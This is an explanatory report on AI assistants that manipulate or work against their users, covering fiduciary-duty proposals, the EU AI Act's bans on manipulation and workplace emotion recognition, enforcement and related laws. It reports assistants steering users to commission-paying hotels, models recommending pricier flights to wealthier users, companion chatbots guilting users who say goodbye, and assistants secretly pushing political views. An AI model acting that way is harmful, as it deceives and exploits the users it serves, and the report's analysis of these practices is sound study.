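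One defence of consent is that adults are entitled to make bargains that others consider foolish, and many are happy to exchange data for a free service. Yeung recognises this liberal principle but argues that agreeing to let a company process your data, even when well informed, is different from agreeing to let it deceive you. Consent would mean more if assistants asked for it when they were about to use the data. Omar could sensibly answer the question "May I use your bank emails to choose a hotel?", but he would learn almost nothing from a general request to "personalise your experience".

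### Why keeping data on the device isn't enough

Running Omar's travel assistant entirely on his phone would give him more privacy, but if the company had trained it to maximise commission, it would still list the Plaza first. It could even use more intimate information to do so, because Omar might let a program on his own phone read things he would never send to a travel site.

The experiments by Priyanshu and colleagues show that an assistant can work against its user even when no seller is involved and it has no commission to earn. The users and flights were invented. Some requests were for the cheapest flight, so a wealthier user's possible preference for comfort could not justify a higher price. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and a firm price limit brought it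 close to zero for most of the capable models. This problem does not depend on where the user's data is stored. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) similarly traces manipulation and dependency to systems that use their understanding of a person to pursue immediate compliance, engagement or commercial value.

Local processing may make steering harder to detect. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers could check whether it recommends more expensive hotels to tired users. If conversations stay on users' phones, neither the company nor an outside auditor can see the pattern unless users volunteer their records.

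### What an assistant's maker owes its users

Some researchers conclude that the companies behind assistants should have the duties of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee or lawyer whom the law requires to act in another person's interests. Lange notes that people confide in assistants for months, come to rely on them and can't inspect how the developer trains or changes them. In Lange's view, a developer that designs an assistant to seem to act for the user must make sure that it does, regardless of the terms of service.

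Lange derives four duties from this. Loyalty means not putting the developer's interests above the user's. Care includes looking for gradual harms that users can't detect themselves. Good faith limits why a developer may change a system that people rely on, and candour requires the developer to tell users about important changes.

The duty of loyalty applies even if nobody suffers harm. A trustee who invests a trust's money in her own venture has breached it even if the venture succeeds. By the same reasoning, the commission-driven assistant wrongs Omar even if the Plaza happens to be the best hotel that night. Lange says a developer must eliminate such a conflict if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's behaviour. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. This is a demanding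 standard for companies that train their assistants partly on engagement.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes similar duties and answers two common objections. The first is that a chatbot is a tool, and tools have no duties. Erickson replies that the duties can fall on the company, and that a product designed to act like a trusted adviser differs from a hammer. The second is that an assistant bound to protect people's interests would become overbearing and refuse to recommend a vape, for example. Erickson thinks it should warn the user and still give the information, as a good adviser would. Erickson also wants assistants to disclose conflicts of interest, such as funding from payday lenders. Disclosure alone may achieve little, since many people in the sponsored-book experiment chose the promoted book despite a warning and labels.

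A promise of loyalty could also make people less careful. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns that people who help to personalise an agent may be too ready to trust it to represent them, although its developer's training decisions still guide it in ways users can't see. The promise therefore needs outside checks.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that negotiate on a person's behalf, turns several legal duties into events that software can detect in a record of the agent's actions. The agent must stay within its authority, keep the person's secrets, make no false claims for them and keep trying when the other side stalls. Loyalty requires only that it never commit the person to terms worse than their limit. This rule is easy to check but weak. If Omar's limit were $250, an agent that booked him the $220 Plaza would pass, even with the quieter Garden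 available for $150. The benchmark separately reports how much better the agent's deal was than the limit, which would reveal the $70 he lost.

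## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Lange and Erickson propose duties of loyalty and care for the makers of assistants. The European Union (EU) has taken a narrower approach and banned certain harmful practices. Its AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and Article 5 lists the banned uses. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting certain people's vulnerabilities. Both have applied since 2 February 2025.

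Two days after that date, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained how it interprets these rules in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly because it considers violations the most serious interference with other people's freedoms, and because they carry the highest fines.

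### The four conditions

A system breaks either ban only if it meets four conditions at once.

| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system | The same |
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
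| Behaviour | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, which has happened or is reasonably likely | Significant harm to that person or another person, which has happened or is reasonably likely |

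The first condition is rarely in doubt for a commercial product, so most of the argument is about the other three.

### Techniques and vulnerabilities

A subliminal technique works outside a person's awareness, for example through an image shown too briefly to notice. A purposefully manipulative technique undermines free choice, often by exploiting a bias or weakness. The Commission's examples include background sound that makes users anxious and highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam.

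The Commission does not read the word "purposefully" in the ban as requiring that somebody intends the manipulation. The ban can apply to a model that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earned good ratings, even if nobody designed it to manipulate. A developer is less likely to breach the ban if the behaviour is incidental and the developer has taken suitable precautions. A chatbot that makes a factual mistake is not normally deceptive under the ban if its developer has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health care.

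The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so in this respect it is wider than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which requires the influence to be hidden. A companion chatbot that openly begs its user to stay could be using such a technique.

Article 5(1)(b) covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The last of these can include extreme poverty, membership of an ethnic or religious minority, heavy debt or temporary unemployment. Loneliness isn't included, because anyone can be lonely, although exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). The Commission's example of a breach is software that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes. Targeting people by the model of their phone or how often they travel doesn't breach Article 5(1)(b), because those facts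 don't identify a vulnerable group.

### Distorted behaviour and its cause

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a technique both changes what someone chooses and substantially reduces their ability to make an informed decision. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect the choice. Article 5(1)(b) does not require a reduction in this ability, because the people it protects are already less able to defend themselves.

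An authority has to show that the technique was likely to change people's behaviour, even if it didn't and even if the company didn't want it to. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would respond, a test that comes from consumer law. That test is of little use when a system writes a different message for each person, so the Commission says authorities may then consider the effect on a particular individual.

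The technique must plausibly cause the distorted behaviour, and the behaviour must plausibly cause the harm. If a chatbot's user becomes depressed because of events in their own life that the company could not have foreseen, the causal link is missing. A randomised experiment, like those on sponsored books and companion apps, would be good evidence that a technique changes behaviour. The link from behaviour to harm is harder to test, because an experiment likely to cause significant harm would be unethical.

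### How much harm is significant

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Serious injuries qualify, but bruises normally do not. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Harm that builds up over time also counts.

This condition leaves a good deal of manipulation outside the ban. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission considers this acceptable because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits last. Susser and colleagues, who think that hidden influence wrongs people even when it serves their goals, would probably disagree.

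The ban could apply to some companion apps and not others. The Commission sees no breach in an app that is more engaging because it seems human, provided it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. An app that makes its users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour can break the ban. One manipulative reply to a user's goodbye, like those De Freitas and colleagues tested, is unlikely to cause significant harm, but months of such replies to someone who is already dependent might.

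Small losses spread over many people are harder to judge. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also says the effects on individuals must be significant in each case. If a booking assistant makes a million travellers overpay by €70 each, the ban probably doesn't apply on the Commission's reading, because no single traveller has suffered much, even though the total loss is €70 million.

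### Where persuasion ends

The ban doesn't cover what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. A system that persuades lawfully is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people able to weigh it. In the Commission's example, a company that openly analyses its customers' emotions to give better support is engaging in persuasion, while one that does so secretly, to offer products at higher prices when a customer is most likely to buy, is engaging in manipulation.

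Consent can also make a technique permissible, as when a language-learning app uses subliminal techniques on people who know about them and have freely agreed. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it. A company that complies with data protection and consumer law is less likely to break the ban.

The Commission adds that persuasion aligns both sides' interests, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This is a poor test on its own, because an honest seller may gain much more from a sale than the buyer does, and the chatbot that secretly helps smokers serves its users' own goal.

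### Emotion recognition at work, at school and elsewhere

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't require proof of harm. The Act's preamble cites the doubtful accuracy of such systems and the power that employers and schools have over people.

A call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its staff are angry, though it may analyse its customers' voices. An employer may not use emotion recognition on job applicants or to look for signs of burnout. Software that detects a driver's fatigue is legal because fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion.

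The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the definition in EU data protection law, the Act's definition does not require that the data can confirm who the person is.

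The pitch and pace of a voice and the rhythm of someone's typing are characteristics of this kind, but the meaning of what they type is not. If a caller says "I can't pay my rent" in a shaking voice, software that infers distress from the shaking is an emotion recognition system. Software that infers it from a transcript alone probably isn't, even if it does so with more confidence. This distinction is odd from the caller's point of view, since the words may reveal more than the voice.

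Because the definition includes "intentions", it covers software that infers from a customer's voice that they are ready to buy. It does not cover a chatbot that infers the same thing from typed messages, so most of the intention economy that Chaudhary and Penn describe would escape these rules.

Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission applies the definition to it for consistency with the rest of the Act, but a court could decide otherwise.

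Outside workplaces and schools, an organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell people no later than their first exposure to it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's draft guidelines applied it to live conversations and to recordings that software analyses later, according to McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*. The organisation only has to inform people, so a caller who objects may have to hang up, unless data protection law requires consent.

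Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban counts as high-risk, which brings further requirements such as human oversight. The EU has postponed those requirements by 16 months, to December 2027.

### Three invented products

The table shows how the manipulation rules would probably apply to three products, though the Commission insists on judging each case on its facts.

| Product | Deciding condition | Likely result |
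|---|---|---|
| A labelled ad chosen from a chat | Technique: none of the banned kinds | Outside the ban |
| A shopping assistant that hides its commission | Harm: too small for ordinary purchases | Outside the ban |
| A voice agent that offers credit when the caller sounds distressed | Harm: depends on the loan | Within the ban if the loan is likely to cause serious financial harm |

In the first case, Dana tells a chatbot that her knees hurt after running and sees an ad for cushioned shoes, clearly marked as an ad. Fitting an ad to a conversation is not manipulative in itself, so whether she bought the shoes or regretted it does not matter. The ad could be manipulative if it falsely claimed that the shoes cure arthritis.

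The shopping assistant tells its user that it has found the best hotel and doesn't mention that the hotel pays it a commission. Presenting a paid recommendation as impartial may well be deceptive, and it could lead people to book a room they would otherwise have rejected. But overpaying by €70 is not significant harm. An assistant that hid a commission while steering someone's retirement savings into a risky investment could break the ban.

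A lender's voice agent might analyse callers' voices and secretly wait for a moment of distress to offer a loan. The ban on emotion recognition doesn't apply, because the caller is a customer rather than an employee or student, but the lender must tell the caller that software is analysing their voice. Distress is not one of the vulnerabilities listed in Article 5(1)(b), but the caller's debts might count as one. The agent's tactic closely resembles the Commission's example of manipulation under Article 5(1)(a). If it also impairs the caller's ability to decide, whether Article 5(1)(a) bans it depends on how harmful the loan is. An expensive loan that the caller cannot repay would probably be harmful enough, and a small, cheap one would not.

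A brief notice that "we analyse your voice" might satisfy the duty to inform without making the sale lawful persuasion, because the caller still wouldn't know that the lender was using the analysis to time its offer. If the agent inferred distress from the caller's words alone, the duty to inform would no longer apply, but Article 5(1)(a) still would.

### What other laws cover

The shopping assistant that hides its commission could still be illegal under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on how businesses treat consumers. The directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change a consumer's decision. It does not require significant harm, so a loss of €70 can be enough. But it protects only consumers dealing with businesses, whereas the AI Act's bans protect anyone.

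The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that Meta needed users' consent to personalise advertising with data from other sites and apps. A European complaint like the American one about Meta's AI chats would probably rely on the GDPR rather than the ban, since ordinary personalised ads are unlikely to cause significant harm.

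The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. It also bars them from targeting ads by profiling people with sensitive data, such as health information. An independent shopping assistant may not count as an online platform, in which case these rules wouldn't apply to it. A separate regulation on political advertising prohibits profiling with sensitive data and requires explicit consent before anyone uses personal data to target political ads online.

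### Fines and enforcement

National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. In cross-border cases, the Commission can decide whether a system is illegal. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the bans within the EU's own institutions.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €140,000.

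Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. It described enforcement as scattered, with several authorities in the same country sometimes responsible for different bans. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) dates wider enforcement of the Act from 2 August 2026. Jarovsky's account of the fines, from 2 December 2026, mentions no company that has had to pay one. The manipulation ban does not yet appear to have a public test case, though this evidence is weak because authorities can investigate without announcing it.

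### The digital omnibus

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the law postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but rolled back nothing already in force. The rules on manipulation therefore remained in force. The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and these bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

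Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Raposo objects that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and is not arguing for a wider ban on manipulation. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Commission's broader package from November 2025 also includes changes to the GDPR and the rules on cookies. Those changes could matter more for personalised advertising than anything in Article 5.

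### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add new rules for online business. It is not yet law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not taken positions as of the next day. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

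The proposal would prohibit any business with an online interface from designing it in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. This would extend a rule that now covers only online platforms, and would include the shopping assistant. The Commission could investigate some widespread breaches itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The proposal also defines vulnerability more broadly than Article 5(1)(b). It includes misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which might cover the distressed caller. The rule on advertising would stop businesses from targeting ads through profiling if they use sensitive data or are reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves it out, according to the EU Internet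 Law & Policy Blog.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) finds that the Act makes significant advances but that parts of its text are unclear. It leaves open whether the Act would protect consumers well enough when AI agents or personalised prices are involved.

### Is the ban too narrow or too vague?

Some critics think the law recognises too few kinds of harm. In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues argued that an early draft should consider the loss of people's time and of their right to an unmanipulated opinion, as well as physical and psychological harm. The Commission now counts financial harm too, but a companion app that wastes an hour of someone's evening would still be well below the law's threshold for harm.

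The best defence of a high threshold is that Article 5 bans a system outright and carries very large fines, while consumer law can deal with lesser harms. This argument is convincing for the hotel booking, but weaker when nobody is buying anything. An assistant that secretly argues for a political policy, like the one in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, might not significantly harm any user, so Article 5 might not cover it. Consumer law wouldn't cover it either if it didn't affect a purchase, and the rules on political advertising might not apply unless somebody had sponsored the messages.

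Other critics object that the law leaves key terms undefined. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Nyrup and colleagues, 2023) proposed a definition because the draft law used the term without one. The final Act still does not define subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or significant harm. Broad terms make it harder for companies to design around the ban, and courts can clarify them over time. Until courts have decided cases, though, companies rely on their own readings of non-binding guidelines, so a cautious company may give up a harmless feature while a bolder company keeps a harmful one.

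California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, sets more specific duties for companion chatbots. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. Checking whether a reminder appeared is much easier than checking whether a chatbot distorted someone's decision. But a companion that meets all these duties could still make an adult feel guilty for saying goodbye. The law also doesn't cover chatbots that businesses use only for customer service.
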